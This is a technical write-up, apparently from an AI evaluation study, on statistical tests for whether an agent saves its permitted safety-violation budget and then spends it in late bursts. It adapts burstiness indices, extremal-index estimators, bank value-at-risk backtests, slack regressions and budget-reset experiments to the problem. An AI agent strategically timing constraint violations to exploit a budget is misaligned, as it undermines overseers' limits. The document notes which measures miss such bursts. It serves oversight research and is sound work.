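To show the difference between B and M, they took a random signal and rearranged its gaps. B stayed at −0.05 throughout. M was 0.02 in the original order, 0.90 when they put gaps of similar length next to each other, and −0.74 when they put short gaps next to long ones. The signal with an M of 0.90 looks bursty because its short gaps form dense stretches.

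M alone doesn't measure clustering. In HAZARD VISITS, a one-step gap follows every long gap, so M is −0.21 even though the violations cluster. In LATE BURST and EVEN, the gaps don't vary, so M is undefined when the end stretches are excluded.

M is more useful for detecting drift. Suppose an agent's first violation comes at step 50, and the gaps between violations then shrink by three steps at a time, from 72 steps to 3. B is −0.29, which suggests that the violations are more regular than random. M is 1 because consecutive gaps are perfectly correlated. Together, the two values show a steady trend that B alone would miss.

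A value of M near zero doesn't prove that the gaps are independent, because M compares only neighboring gaps. The Wikipedia editor's M is 0.017, for example. Karsai and Jo also divide the edits into bursty trains, which are groups of events with no gap longer than a chosen limit. If the gaps were independent, the number of edits per train would follow an exponential distribution, with very few large trains. The editor has far more large trains than an exponential distribution would produce.

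Grouping violations into trains also avoids the problem with LATE BURST, because the evaluator compares each gap with a fixed limit instead of with the other gaps. If the limit is six steps, LATE BURST has one train of 25 violations, HAZARD VISITS has five trains of five, and EVEN has 25 trains of one.

### Counts in equal bins

The Fano factor uses counts instead of gaps. The evaluator divides the episode into equal bins, counts the violations in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. For a Poisson process the result is 1 on average, and clustering raises it. *Distribution of population averaged observables in stochastic gene expression* (2014) calls it a common measure of burstiness in gene expression.

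With 50-step bins, every example episode with unit costs has a mean of 1.25 violations per bin. LATE BURST has all 25 in one bin and none in the other 19, so the variance is 29.7 and the Fano factor 23.75. It needs no special treatment of the ends, because clean bins count wherever they are. But the results depend on the length of the bins:

| Episode | 5-step bins | 50-step bins | 200-step bins |
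|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 0.875 | 0.15 | 0 |
| RANDOM, on average | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 4.875 | 3.75 | 0 |
| LATE BURST | 4.875 | 23.75 | 20 |
| EARLY BURST | 4.875 | 23.75 | 20 |

RANDOM averages less than 1 because its total is fixed at 25, which limits how much the counts can vary. As with windowed cost, five-step bins are too short to distinguish a run of five from a run of 25. With 200-step bins, each bin of HAZARD VISITS contains exactly one run, so the sequence looks perfectly regular. For this reason, physicists often calculate the Fano factor over a range of bin lengths. *Low-frequency output fluctuations in an open exclusion process with particle pausing* (2026), which counts particles leaving a simulated track, uses twelve bin lengths.

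The Fano factor also depends on where the bins start. If each run in HAZARD VISITS started one step earlier, its first violation would fall into the previous bin, and the Fano factor with 50-step bins would drop from 3.75 to 2.15. If the runs started two steps earlier, it would drop to 1.35, which is within the normal range for RANDOM. Maximum windowed cost avoids this problem because its window slides along the episode. An evaluator can similarly calculate the Fano factor for several bin starting points and average the results.

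A different mistake is to average the episodes before calculating the Fano factor. Suppose an agent has one burst of 25 violations in each of 128 episodes, and each burst falls within a single 50-step bin that varies at random between episodes. Each episode has a Fano factor of 23.75. Averaging the counts across episodes first spreads the bursts across the bins, and the Fano factor falls to about 0.19, close to EVEN's 0.15. The gene expression paper describes the same effect in measurements averaged over many cells, where the variance shrinks as the number of cells grows.

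Neuroscientists usually calculate the Fano factor across repeated trials, which measures how much counts vary between trials rather than how events cluster within one. An agent that produced LATE BURST in every episode would always have 25 violations in the same bin, so its Fano factor across episodes would be 0. *Testing the Odds of Inherent versus Observed Over-dispersion in Neural Spike Counts* (2016) warns that most methods for measuring variability between trials ignore the uncertainty from having few trials, and proposes a test based on how much the Fano factor varies by chance.

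### The extremal index

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes measure clustering with the extremal index, θ. It usually equals one divided by the average number of extreme events in a cluster, so it is 1 when extreme events occur singly and 0.2 when they come in fives. This interpretation requires mild extra assumptions, as Robert (2008) notes in *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values*.

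The formal definition of θ uses the probability that a record contains no extreme events. If a long record contains τ extreme events on average, this probability is about e^(−θτ). For an agent that averages two violations per episode, about 14% of episodes are clean if violations occur independently, and about 67% are clean if they come in clusters of five. The mean number of violations is the same in both cases, but clustering concentrates them in fewer episodes.

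The simplest estimator divides the episode into blocks and treats all violations in the same block as a cluster:

θ = blocks with at least one violation / total number of violations

Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026), in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems*, instead use an estimator by Ferro and Segers that is based on the gaps. Apart from small corrections for short records, it is

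θ = 2m²/(mean of the squared gaps) = 2/(1 + r²)

and any result above 1 counts as 1. This depends only on r, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, just as B does. It therefore contains the same information as B and has the same problem with a single burst.

A third estimator, by Süveges and Davison, treats every gap of up to K steps as part of a cluster. Bücher, Posch and Schmidtke (2018), in *Using the Extremal Index for Value-At-Risk Backtesting*, use it with K = 6. It chooses the θ that maximizes the log-likelihood

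(N − N₁)·log(1 − θ) + 2N₁·log θ − θ·p·S

where N is the number of gaps, N₁ is the number longer than K, S is the total number of steps by which those gaps exceed K, and p is the share of steps with a violation. In LATE BURST no gap is longer than six steps, so only the first term remains, and it is largest at θ = 0.

| Episode | Blocks of 50 steps | Ferro and Segers | K-gap, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
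| EVEN | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| RANDOM | about 0.6 | usually 0.8 to 1 | about 0.9 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| LATE BURST | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| EARLY BURST | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | 1 | undefined | undefined |

The K-gap estimator detects both bursts without using the end stretches, because it compares each gap with a fixed number of steps. The block estimator does too, but its estimate is well below 1 even for RANDOM, since a 50-step block often contains several unrelated violations. Like the Fano factor, it also depends on where the block edges fall. Starting each run in HAZARD VISITS one step earlier would double its estimate to 0.4.

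The estimators can differ on real data as well. Bücher and colleagues looked at the 20 largest losses in about 800 days of S&P 500 returns. The block estimator gave 0.45, the K-gap estimator 0.51, and an estimator based on the largest loss in each block 0.62. All three indicate clustering, but the first implies an average of 2.2 losses per cluster and the last implies 1.6.

Violations can cluster even when the disturbances that cause them are independent. In *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, Ye and Tang (2026) study controllers that repeatedly plan several steps ahead while rare, very large shocks hit the system. The effect of each shock fades over several steps. If a shock pushes a temperature to three times the permitted deviation, and the deviation then shrinks by 20% per step, the system violates the limit for five steps in a row. Ye and Tang derive the extremal index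 from the system's dynamics and use it to limit the probability of any violation over the whole planning period, instead of the probability at each step.

In simulations of two chemical reactors in series, a safety margin suited to large shocks cut the violation rate by a factor of about 6, compared with a margin that assumed a normal distribution. Adding the clustering correction cut the rate by a further factor of 8. For a simulated vehicle passing an obstacle, the corresponding factors were about 10 and 1.1.

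The additional reduction probably comes more from the stricter target than from the index itself. For a small probability ε of any violation in N steps, the definition of θ implies a probability of about ε/(θN) at each step. This limit is stricter than allowing ε at every step whenever θN is above 1, but clustering lowers θ and so loosens it.

### A test for clustered violations

Bücher and colleagues developed two tests for banks' daily forecasts of value at risk (VaR). A violation is a day when the loss exceeds the forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, violations of a 1% VaR occur on 1% of days and don't cluster.

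Both tests estimate θ and reject the forecasts if the estimate is significantly below 1. Bücher and colleagues simulate 10,000 records without clustering to find out how low the estimate can fall by chance. The K-gap test uses only the dates of the violations. The sliding-block test also uses their size by dividing each day's loss by that day's VaR. It finds the largest ratio in every stretch of 40 consecutive days and calculates how unusual that ratio is in the whole record. Losses just below the VaR therefore also affect the result.

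In one set of simulations, market volatility changed over time but the VaR forecast stayed fixed, so violations clustered in volatile periods. The table gives the tests' power, the share of simulated records in which they detected the clustering. It covers the setting with the strongest clustering, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the best result among four older tests, which use the gaps or check whether one violation directly follows another.

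| VaR level and days | Violations expected | K-gap | Sliding blocks | Best older test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 252 days | about 13 | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| 5%, 1,000 days | 50 | 62% | 74% | 58% |
| 5%, 2,500 days | 125 | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 1%, 1,000 days | 10 | 37% | 74% | 22% |
| 1%, 2,500 days | 25 | 64% | 97% | 40% |

With 25 violations, the same number as in most of the example episodes, the K-gap test missed this clustering about a third of the time. The sliding-block test rarely missed it, and its power barely fell when violations became rarer, because it still used all the near-violations. With the mildest clustering and 25 violations, the K-gap test had a power of only 9% and the sliding-block test 23%.

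Neither test was best in every setting. When Bücher and colleagues fitted a volatility model that was too simple for the simulated market, the K-gap test did better in some cases. Over 1,000 days with a 5% VaR, it rejected the forecasts in 43% of records, compared with 29% for sliding blocks.

These simulations produce clusters that can recur throughout a record, so they don't measure how well the tests detect one isolated burst. The K-gap test would still reject random placement for LATE BURST, because the gaps between 25 randomly placed violations are almost never all six steps or less.

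False alarms are a more serious concern. When Bücher and colleagues used the correct volatility model but estimated it from only 500 days, the K-gap test rejected the forecasts in 19% of 2,500-day records and the sliding-block test in 16%, instead of 5%. Both rates fell to 6% when they estimated the model from 5,000 days. An evaluator who estimates how dangerous each part of a task is from a few episodes, then tests for clustering beyond what those estimates predict, may have the same problem.

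The sliding-block test is attractive for agents whose constraint is a limit on a measured quantity, because it can use near-violations. For a robot with a speed limit, the ratio of its speed to the limit would replace the ratio of the loss to the VaR. But a robot's speed changes gradually, so fast steps follow fast steps even if its budget has no effect on its behavior, and the test would probably detect clustering in almost any such robot. For an agent that deletes files without permission, each step is either a violation or not, so there are no near-violations to use.

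### Few violations and graded costs

Suppose an agent's only violations are at steps 801 to 805. B without end stretches is again −1. With separate end stretches, the corrected version A is 0.71, and random placement of five violations gives a value at least that high in only one or two of every thousand episodes. The Fano factor with 50-step bins is 4.75, which occurs only if all five violations fall in the same bin. Under random placement, the probability of that is about 5 in a million. The K-gap estimate is 0, which is even less likely. So the choice of index matters even more when there are few violations.

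A gives the weakest evidence because it mostly reflects the longest clean stretch. If the five violations were spread evenly over steps 801 to 849, A would fall only to 0.70 and the Fano factor would stay the same. The K-gap estimate would rise to 1 because every gap would be 12 steps.

The gap-based indices don't account for the size of a violation, so they don't detect SINGLE SEVERE STEP. To allow for graded costs, an evaluator can calculate the Fano factor from the cost in each bin instead of the number of violations. SINGLE SEVERE STEP then has a Fano factor of 23.75, the same as LATE BURST.

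This version depends on the unit of cost. If every violation in EVEN cost 10 instead of 1, its Fano factor with 50-step bins would rise from 0.15 to 1.5, even though the timing would be the same. Comparing the result with shuffled copies of the episode, as with windowed cost, removes this effect.

### Saving and early spending look the same

None of these indices can distinguish an agent that saves its budget from one that uses it early. Reversing an episode in time doesn't change the lengths of the gaps, so their mean and standard deviation stay the same, and so does B. It swaps the two members of each pair of neighboring gaps, which doesn't change their correlation, M. If the bins divide the episode exactly, the Fano factor also stays the same, because the counts are only reordered. The estimators of the extremal index in the table above don't change either.

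Reversing LATE BURST moves its violations to steps 176 to 200:

| | LATE BURST | LATE BURST reversed |
|---|---|---|
| B, with end stretches | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fano factor, 50-step bins | 23.75 | 23.75 |
| K-gap estimate of θ | 0 | 0 |
| Slack just before the burst | 20 | 4.375 |
| Lowest slack | −4.375 | −20 |

The same is true of gradual changes. The agent whose gaps shrink from 72 steps to three builds up a slack of 5.9 before its violations become frequent enough to use it. When the order of the gaps is reversed, the agent starts with frequent violations and falls 5.9 behind schedule before they become less frequent. B is −0.29 and M is 1 for both orders.

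## Testing whether violations follow unspent budget

The burstiness indices can't distinguish saving from early spending. To detect budget banking, an evaluator has to test whether violations become more likely when the agent has unspent budget. Statisticians have developed similar tests to check whether anything known in advance predicts a bank's next breach of a loss limit.

### Loss limits at banks

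A bank's daily 1% value at risk (VaR) forecast is the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in a 250-day trading year. Under a 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank regulation, banks may use their own VaR forecasts to determine how much capital they must hold, so supervisors need to check those forecasts.

Value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts can be wrong because violations are too frequent, or because they cluster even though their frequency is right. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, point out that clusters are dangerous because large losses in rapid succession are more likely to bankrupt a bank. Clusters are also hard to avoid with historical simulation, a common method that takes the VaR from the worst returns in a past period, such as the last 250 days. When markets become turbulent, violations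 accumulate while the forecast slowly rises.

Paul Kupiec's test from 1995 checks only the frequency. Suppose there are K violations in T days. If each day has the same chance q of a violation, independently of the others, the likelihood of the record is

L(q) = q^K · (1 − q)^(T − K)

The test statistic is 2[log L(K/T) − log L(p)], where K/T is the rate that best fits the data and p is the promised rate of 1%. In large samples, an accurate forecast produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time. With that cutoff, the test accepts 5 to 16 violations over 1,000 days. Ten violations match the promised rate exactly, so the statistic is zero even if they fall on ten consecutive days.

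Kupiec's statistic doesn't depend on the order in which violations occur, but regulators still rely on the count of violations. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) states that his test underlies the traffic-light system that the Basel rules use to grade banks' models.

### Tests that use the order of violations

Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test uses the record to estimate the chance of a violation after a clean day and the chance after a day with a violation. If violations are independent, the two chances are equal, so the test compares the likelihood of the record under two separate rates with its likelihood under a single rate. It is called a Markov test because it assumes that only the previous day matters.

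This assumption makes the test miss some obvious clusters. If an agent violates a constraint at every other step from 801 to 849, no violation directly follows another, so the Markov test shows nothing unusual.

Christoffersen and Pelletier instead test the gaps between violations. If violations are independent, the chance of another one is the same however long ago the last one was. Their alternative is a Weibull distribution, in which this chance changes with the time D since the last violation:

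chance per day = a^b · b · D^(b − 1)

With b = 1, the chance of another violation is constant over time. With b below 1, it is high just after a violation and then falls, which produces many short gaps and a few very long ones. The test checks whether b differs from 1.

They also use the stretches without violations at either end of the record, by including the probability of a gap at least that long in the likelihood. This solves the problem that made LATE BURST look perfectly regular on the burstiness parameter.

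The table applies both tests to the example episodes. In large samples, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Violations | Rate after a clean step | Rate after a violation | Markov statistic | Weibull b | Weibull statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 2.6% | 0% | 1.2 | no finite estimate | – |
| HAZARD VISITS | 0.5% | 80% | 146 | 0.39 | 62 |
| LATE BURST | 0.1% | 96% | 210 | 0.37 | 104 |
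| EARLY BURST | 0% | 96% | 218 | 0.39 | 111 |
| Every other step, 801 to 849 | 2.6% | 0% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 77 |

Both tests give EARLY BURST a slightly higher value than LATE BURST, so neither is evidence of saving.

The Ljung-Box test can detect correlation across more than one step. It correlates the violation record with copies of itself shifted by one step, two steps and so on, then takes a weighted sum of the squared correlations. For the burst at every other step, the statistic is only 0.7 with one shift. With five shifts it is about 1,770, compared with a 5% threshold of 11.1, because it then includes violations two and four steps apart.

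### Predicting violations from other information

All these tests use only the violation record, but a bank has much more information when it makes its forecast. In 2004, Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a regression that can include any of this information. If the forecasts are accurate, nothing known the day before should help predict a violation.

*Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) uses a version for yes-or-no outcomes, called a logit. Its predictors are whether there was a violation the day before and the VaR forecast. The test jointly checks whether the predictors have any effect and whether the overall violation rate is the promised 1%.

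Using the VaR forecast as a predictor can reveal errors that leave no clusters. An estimate based on 250 days is sometimes too high by chance. Violations then occur on fewer than 1% of days, and a regression can detect that high forecasts go with few violations.

### How the bank tests compare

Berkowitz and colleagues obtained daily profits, losses and VaR forecasts from four trading desks at a large international bank. The records covered 873, 811, 623 and 623 days, or 2,930 observations in total.

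With so few violations, the textbook thresholds are unreliable. In simulations of accurate 1% forecasts over 250 days, one test that should have given false alarms 10% of the time gave them 53% of the time, and another gave them only 2.5% of the time. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore generated 9,999 records with independent violations at the forecast rate, calculated the statistic for each, and ranked the real record's statistic among them. They broke ties at random because short records often produce identical statistics.

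To measure the tests' power, they fitted a model of changing volatility to each desk and used it to simulate new profits and losses. They then made VaR forecasts by historical simulation, which reacts too slowly to changes in volatility. The table shows how often each test rejected these forecasts at a 10% false alarm rate over 1,000 days, when about ten violations are expected.

| Test | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Desk 3 | Desk 4 |
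|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec's count | 3% | 7% | 1% | 9% |
| Markov | 17% | 17% | 4% | 20% |
| Weibull gaps | 18% | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Gaps in whole days | 34% | 42% | 4% | 50% |
| Ljung-Box, five shifts | 52% | 36% | 15% | 42% |
| Regression | 62% | 53% | 53% | 57% |

The regression did best on every desk. The gap test in the fourth row counts time in whole days, whereas the Weibull distribution treats time as continuous. But with 5% VaR forecasts, which produce about 50 violations in 1,000 days, this gap test beat the regression on desk 2 (78% against 70%) and desk 4 (84% against 73%).

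Kupiec's count test had a detection rate below its false alarm rate. Historical simulation adjusts to recent losses, so the number of violations stays closer to the expected number than it would by chance. For the same reason, a count test would miss an agent that always uses exactly its budget.

Desk 3 is the most informative case for agents. The clustering tests rejected at most slightly more often than their false alarm rate, so the desk's simulated violations can hardly have clustered. The regression still rejected half the records, probably because its predictors included the VaR forecast. A test that includes the right variable can therefore find a dependence that clustering tests miss.

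The Weibull test performed better in Christoffersen and Pelletier's earlier study. With 5% VaR forecasts, 1,250 days and a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected the problem in 65.2% of records, compared with 29.8% for the Markov test. They simulated a different market, and their tests did not check whether the overall rate was correct.

On the bank's actual records, the tests often gave conflicting results. For Desk 4, which had four violations, Ljung-Box with five shifts rejected the forecasts (p = 0.009), but the regression did not (p = 0.177). Desk 3 had one violation instead of about six, so several tests rejected its forecasts even though a single violation can't cluster. The regression is best on average in simulations, but it isn't necessarily the best test for every record.

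### Regressing an agent's violations on its slack

Dimitriadis and Puke distinguish bank tests by the information they condition on. For budget banking, the relevant information is running slack. No published study appears to have regressed an agent's violations on it, but adapting the bank regression is straightforward:

log-odds of a violation at step t = α + β·slack(t − 1) + γ·t/T + δ·hazard(t)

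Slack has to be measured before step t, because a violation at that step lowers it. If agents bank unspent budget, β should be positive. With a β of 0.1, for example, 20 units of slack multiply the odds of a violation by 7.4, so a 2.5% chance at zero slack rises to about 16%.

Slack summarizes the agent's past spending in one number, which theory suggests is enough. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents whose cumulative cost must never exceed the budget. It shows that such an agent can act optimally if it knows its current situation and cumulative cost, without the rest of the cost history. With the budget and step number fixed, slack and cumulative cost contain the same information.

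The time term accounts for drift and for hazards that always come late. With it, the regression compares agents at the same step and tests whether those that have violated less so far violate more now. This test works only if slack at a given step differs between episodes. An agent that repeats LATE BURST exactly has a slack of 20 at step 800 every time, so a regression cannot separate the effect of slack from the effect of the step number.

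The hazard variable should describe the task, not the result of the agent's choices. In the earlier example of the budget-checking robot, hazard(t) should record whether the direct route is flooded. If it records whether the robot is standing in water, the regression will attribute every violation to the water and none to the slack that led the robot there. For a language-model agent, hazard(t) might record whether a forbidden shortcut is available at time t, which is harder to measure than flooding.

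A third problem is that slack falls during a burst while violations continue. One solution is to predict only the start of each burst, using steps that follow several clean ones. This also keeps a single long hazard from counting as 25 separate pieces of evidence.

Finally, episodes differ in difficulty. If an agent violates the constraint at 4% of steps in hard episodes and 1% in easy ones, then by step 800 its average slack is −12 in the hard episodes and 12 in the easy ones. Violations are then more common where slack is low, so β comes out negative even if the agent ignores its budget, and this could hide real banking. Giving each episode its own baseline rate accounts for the difference in difficulty but creates another bias.

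### Why fixed totals make slack predictive

Suppose an evaluator studies only episodes that use exactly their budget, like the six example episodes. If 25 violations fall at random steps, the chance of one at the next step is the number still to come divided by the number of steps left:

(25 − C(t))/(T − t) = 25/T + slack(t)/(T − t)

The chance of a violation rises with slack, even though the steps are random and no agent is responding to anything. With 200 steps left, it is zero at a slack of −5, 2.5% at 0, and 5% at 5. A regression on many draws of RANDOM would therefore find a strong effect of slack. The formula is the same as the threshold in Tomashevskiy's budget controller with a context factor of 1, but here it results only from how the evaluator chose the episodes.

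Using a separate baseline for each episode has a similar effect, because it fixes the episode's average rate. Any violations that don't happen early must happen later.

An evaluator can correct for this by comparing β with its value in episodes that have the same totals but no dependence on slack. To get a p-value for β, the evaluator can shuffle the steps within each episode, as for maximum windowed cost, then recalculate the slack and rerun the regression after each shuffle. This resembles the simulated thresholds in the bank study, except that banks know the promised rate and can simulate new records directly. An agent's natural rate of violations is unknown, so the evaluator has to keep the observed totals.

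Shuffling all steps would also scatter the hazards. To prevent this, evaluators can swap only steps with the same hazard level, or keep runs of violations together. They can also fit the regression without slack, simulate episodes from it, and keep those with matching totals.

If the same hazard appears late in every episode, a simpler analysis may be enough. For each episode, the evaluator records the agent's unspent budget when it reaches the hazard and whether it enters, then shuffles the unspent budgets between episodes. The evaluator should not select episodes by their final cost. Entry is also a better measure than burst length, because if the system stops an agent that has used up its budget, a smaller unspent budget automatically means a shorter burst.

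β can also be positive simply because the agent stops committing violations once its budget is spent, which is ordinary compliance. Restricting the regression to steps where the remaining budget still allows a violation removes most of this effect. If β remains positive, the agent is adjusting its behavior before it reaches the limit.

### Maximum slack as a test for lateness

When an episode uses exactly its budget, maximum slack has a simple statistical interpretation. If we divide slack by the total cost K, we get

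slack(t)/K = t/T − C(t)/K

The first term is the share of the episode that has passed, and the second is the share of violations that have happened. Their largest difference is a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of whether events come later than an even distribution would predict. (Berkowitz and colleagues also report a test with this name, but they apply it to the frequencies in the violation record.)

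For n independent violations, the 5% threshold is about √(1.5/n), which is 0.245 for 25 violations. Only LATE BURST exceeds it, scoring 20/25 = 0.8. HAZARD VISITS scores 0.1 and EARLY BURST 0. Unlike the bank tests for clustering, this test distinguishes saving from early spending.

The threshold assumes that the 25 violations are independent, but violations within a burst are not. If each cause produces five violations in a row, an episode with 25 violations contains only five independent events, and the threshold is then about 0.55. The agent from the discussion of window limits, which makes five runs of five violations from step 751 onward, scores 0.75 and still exceeds it. Five independent runs would all fall in the last quarter of an episode only about one time in a thousand.

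LATE BURST contains only one event, a block of 25 violations. The block can start anywhere from step 1 to step 976, and 18% of these starting positions are at step 801 or later, so LATE BURST alone is no evidence that the agent tends to violate late. The score of 0.8 looks like overwhelming evidence only because the calculation counts one event 25 times. SINGLE SEVERE STEP also scores 0.8, and a single random step falls that late in 20% of cases.

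If an agent underspends its budget d, the evaluator should replace d with the agent's actual number of violations when calculating this statistic. Otherwise, an agent with a budget of 25 and five evenly spaced violations would appear to violate late, although it has only violated rarely.

Even a valid result shows only that violations come late. Suppose an agent never considers its budget, but its chance of a violation rises steadily from zero to 5% over the episode. Among episodes with exactly 25 violations, the statistic exceeds 0.245 more than half the time.

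### Changing the budget

An experiment can separate the effect of slack from the effects of time and hazards more reliably than a regression can. The evaluator changes only the agent's budget. If the agent is banking budget, the burst of violations should change size, move or disappear. If a hazard on a fixed route or a chain of errors causes the burst, it should stay the same.

The most direct version of the test copies an episode partway through. Suppose an agent with a budget of 25 has incurred no cost by step 800. The evaluator saves this state and continues from it many times. In each continuation, the agent is told at random that it has either 25 or 5 units left. Both groups have the same history and face the same hazards, so any systematic difference in later cost comes from the message. With a language-model agent, the evaluator can reuse the conversation up to that point and change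 only the line about the budget.

| Cause of LATE BURST | 25 units shown at step 800 | 5 units shown at step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks its budget | 25 violations in a burst | at most about 5, or none |
| Crosses a hazard on a fixed route | 25 | 25 |
| Made an error much earlier | 25 | 25 |
| Follows a learned schedule | 25 | 25 |

An evaluator should measure windowed cost after the message as well as total cost, because the change in total cost can't distinguish LATE BURST from an agent that spreads its remaining budget evenly. That agent would also go from 25 violations to 5, but its 25 violations would occur once every eight steps instead of in one block. Its largest cost in any 50 steps would be 7, compared with 25 for LATE BURST.

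The real limit also has to stay the same for both groups. If the system stops the second group after five violations, the burst will be shorter whether or not the agent reads the message.

The opposite change is to add budget. An agent that has used its whole budget by step 25, as in EARLY BURST, could learn at step 400 that it has another 25 units. If a second burst follows only in the group that receives this message, the agent is responding to available budget. This shows that the agent could bank budget, but not that it does, because it did not save the new units.

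A lack of response is harder to interpret. The agent may ignore the displayed number and keep its own count, since a language-model agent can find its earlier violations in the conversation. The evaluator can then change the actual spending, for example by forcing 15 violations before step 800 in half of the episodes. However, an agent that has violated 15 times without consequences may learn that violations are harmless.

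Training can also make this test misleading. Kwon and colleagues compared training records made with one fixed budget and records made with many different budgets. With a fixed budget, the agent sees a small remaining budget only after it has incurred cost. In a grid world with a hidden goal, the fixed-budget records covered 179 of 400 combinations of target reward and remaining budget, while the varied records covered all 400. An agent trained on a fixed budget has never had only 5 units left before incurring any cost, so its reaction to a message saying it has 5 left may be poor evidence of its normal behavior.

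### Why the message needs a placebo

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, show that a budget message can easily mislead an evaluator. They gave a language model short programs to repair and limited the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the main experiment, the limit allowed about two attempts. They told some agents the limit, told others nothing about it, and gave a third group an unrelated sentence of similar length about being part of a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

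| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No practical limit | 73.5% |
| Limit, no message | 53.5% |
| Limit, unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, budget stated | 57.9% |

Nabi and colleagues conclude that the content of the budget message added nothing. Compared with no message, stating the budget appeared to help by 4.4 percentage points (the 95% interval excluded zero), but an unrelated sentence helped by 7.2 points. A countdown at every turn did no better than a neutral line at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%).

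The study measured task success and token use, not violations, and an agent with two attempts has little opportunity to save any of its budget. Nabi and colleagues also note that agents can count actions but can't easily track their own token use. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that an agent would save part of a budget of 25 countable violations for later. It does mean a reset experiment needs a third group, which receives a message of the same form but keeps its budget unchanged.

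The tone of the message also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated under a time limit. A short reminder to act urgently, without any numbers, changed their behavior more than an exact countdown did. A message that the allowance has suddenly fallen to 5 might similarly make an agent cautious because it sounds like a warning. An evaluator can test this by giving another group an equally urgent message that leaves the allowance at 25.

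### What agents do with different budgets

No published study appears to have reset an agent's displayed budget partway through an episode and recorded the timing of its violations. The closest evidence comes from studies that varied the budget between episodes.

Some agents hardly respond to the size of their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini-2.5-Pro, a language model from Google, a budget of either 30 or 100 tool calls for finding information. The model averaged 13.77 searches with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger one. It used less than half of even the smaller budget, so the limit may not have mattered. An agent whose violations were just as unresponsive to its budget would give the same results in every group of a reset experiment.

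A more capable agent isn't necessarily better at tracking its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need. The correlation between general ability and the quality of these predictions was only about 0.35. Predicting future needs is a different skill from responding to unspent budget, but an evaluator shouldn't infer either from an agent's general performance.

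Lamb and colleagues found that training with penalties for overspending can make a model respond to its stated budget. They assigned budgets at random during training, which kept the model from treating a large budget as a sign of a hard task. The trained model generally used more steps and tokens when its stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks, but its use of API calls depended much more on task difficulty. The same agent can therefore respond to a budget for one resource and largely ignore a budget for another, although Lamb and colleagues trained a separate version for each resource.

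These are all budgets for resources, but safety budgets appear in work on agents that adapt to new tasks without further training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the cost budget on test tasks and measured reward and average episode cost. Its method kept average cost within most of the budgets, while a comparison method had a cost of around 6 when the budget was 1. These averages don't show when the costs occurred.

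Kwon and colleagues' experiments come closest to what a test for banking needs. They drew a new budget at random for each deployment, a series of up to 50 episodes on the same task, and used the same draws for every method. Their agents also learned from a teacher whose behavior depended on unspent budget. On the running tasks, once the teacher had discovered the speed limit, it ran at the fastest speed whose cost fitted the remaining budget. An agent that imitates this teacher has a reason to speed up when more budget remains. Since the budgets were random and the agents received the cost of every step, a slack regression would need no new training and possibly no new episodes.

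## How many episodes an evaluation needs

Whether existing recordings are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One episode can show that violations cluster, but finding a rare case of budget banking can take hundreds of episodes. Researchers planning a study usually aim for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real pattern (80% power).

### Is an episode clustered?

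One episode is enough for LATE BURST. There are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁹ ways to place 25 violations in 1,000 steps, and only 976 of them put the violations all in a row. The probability of such a burst under random placement is therefore about 2 in 10⁴⁷.

Much smaller bursts can also be convincing. If an episode contains only three violations, they fall on consecutive steps by chance about 6 times in a million. If it contains only two, they are adjacent by chance 0.2% of the time. With 25 violations, adjacent pairs are common, so a pair is strong evidence only when violations are rare.

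These probabilities apply to an episode that the evaluator picked without looking at the violations. Someone who searches 1,000 episodes with two violations each should expect to find about two neighboring pairs by chance. One clustered episode also doesn't show how often the agent's violations cluster.

### Do bursts come late?

When testing whether bursts tend to start late in an episode, each burst counts as one observation, however many violations it contains. If timing is random, a short burst has a 20% chance of starting in the last fifth of an episode, which is after step 800 in a 1,000-step episode. If two episodes have one burst each, the chance that both bursts start that late is 4%, just low enough to count as evidence at the usual 5% threshold.

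A sign test needs more bursts because it only records whether each one starts in the first or second half of the episode. If both halves are equally likely, the probability that all bursts start late is 6.3% for four bursts and 3.1% for five, so the evaluator needs five out of five to get below the usual 5% threshold.

These are the smallest possible numbers, and they assume an agent that always bursts late. Suppose instead that half of its bursts start in the last fifth of the episode and the others are spread evenly over the rest. To reach 80% power, an evaluator who counts the bursts that start in the last fifth needs 17 bursts in total, and concludes that they come late if at least seven start there. The sign test needs roughly 40, because only 69% of this agent's bursts start in the second half, which isn't far from the 50% expected by chance.

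The evaluator has to choose the last fifth before seeing the data, though. Anyone who sets the cutoff at step 800 after looking at LATE BURST will get a misleadingly low p-value.

### Does slack predict the bursts?

Late bursts alone don't show budget banking. In the slack regression, the number of burst starts required depends on the strength of the effect, β, and on how much slack varies between episodes at the same step. If s is the standard deviation of that slack, a standard approximation for rare events gives

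burst starts needed ≈ 6.2/(β·s)²

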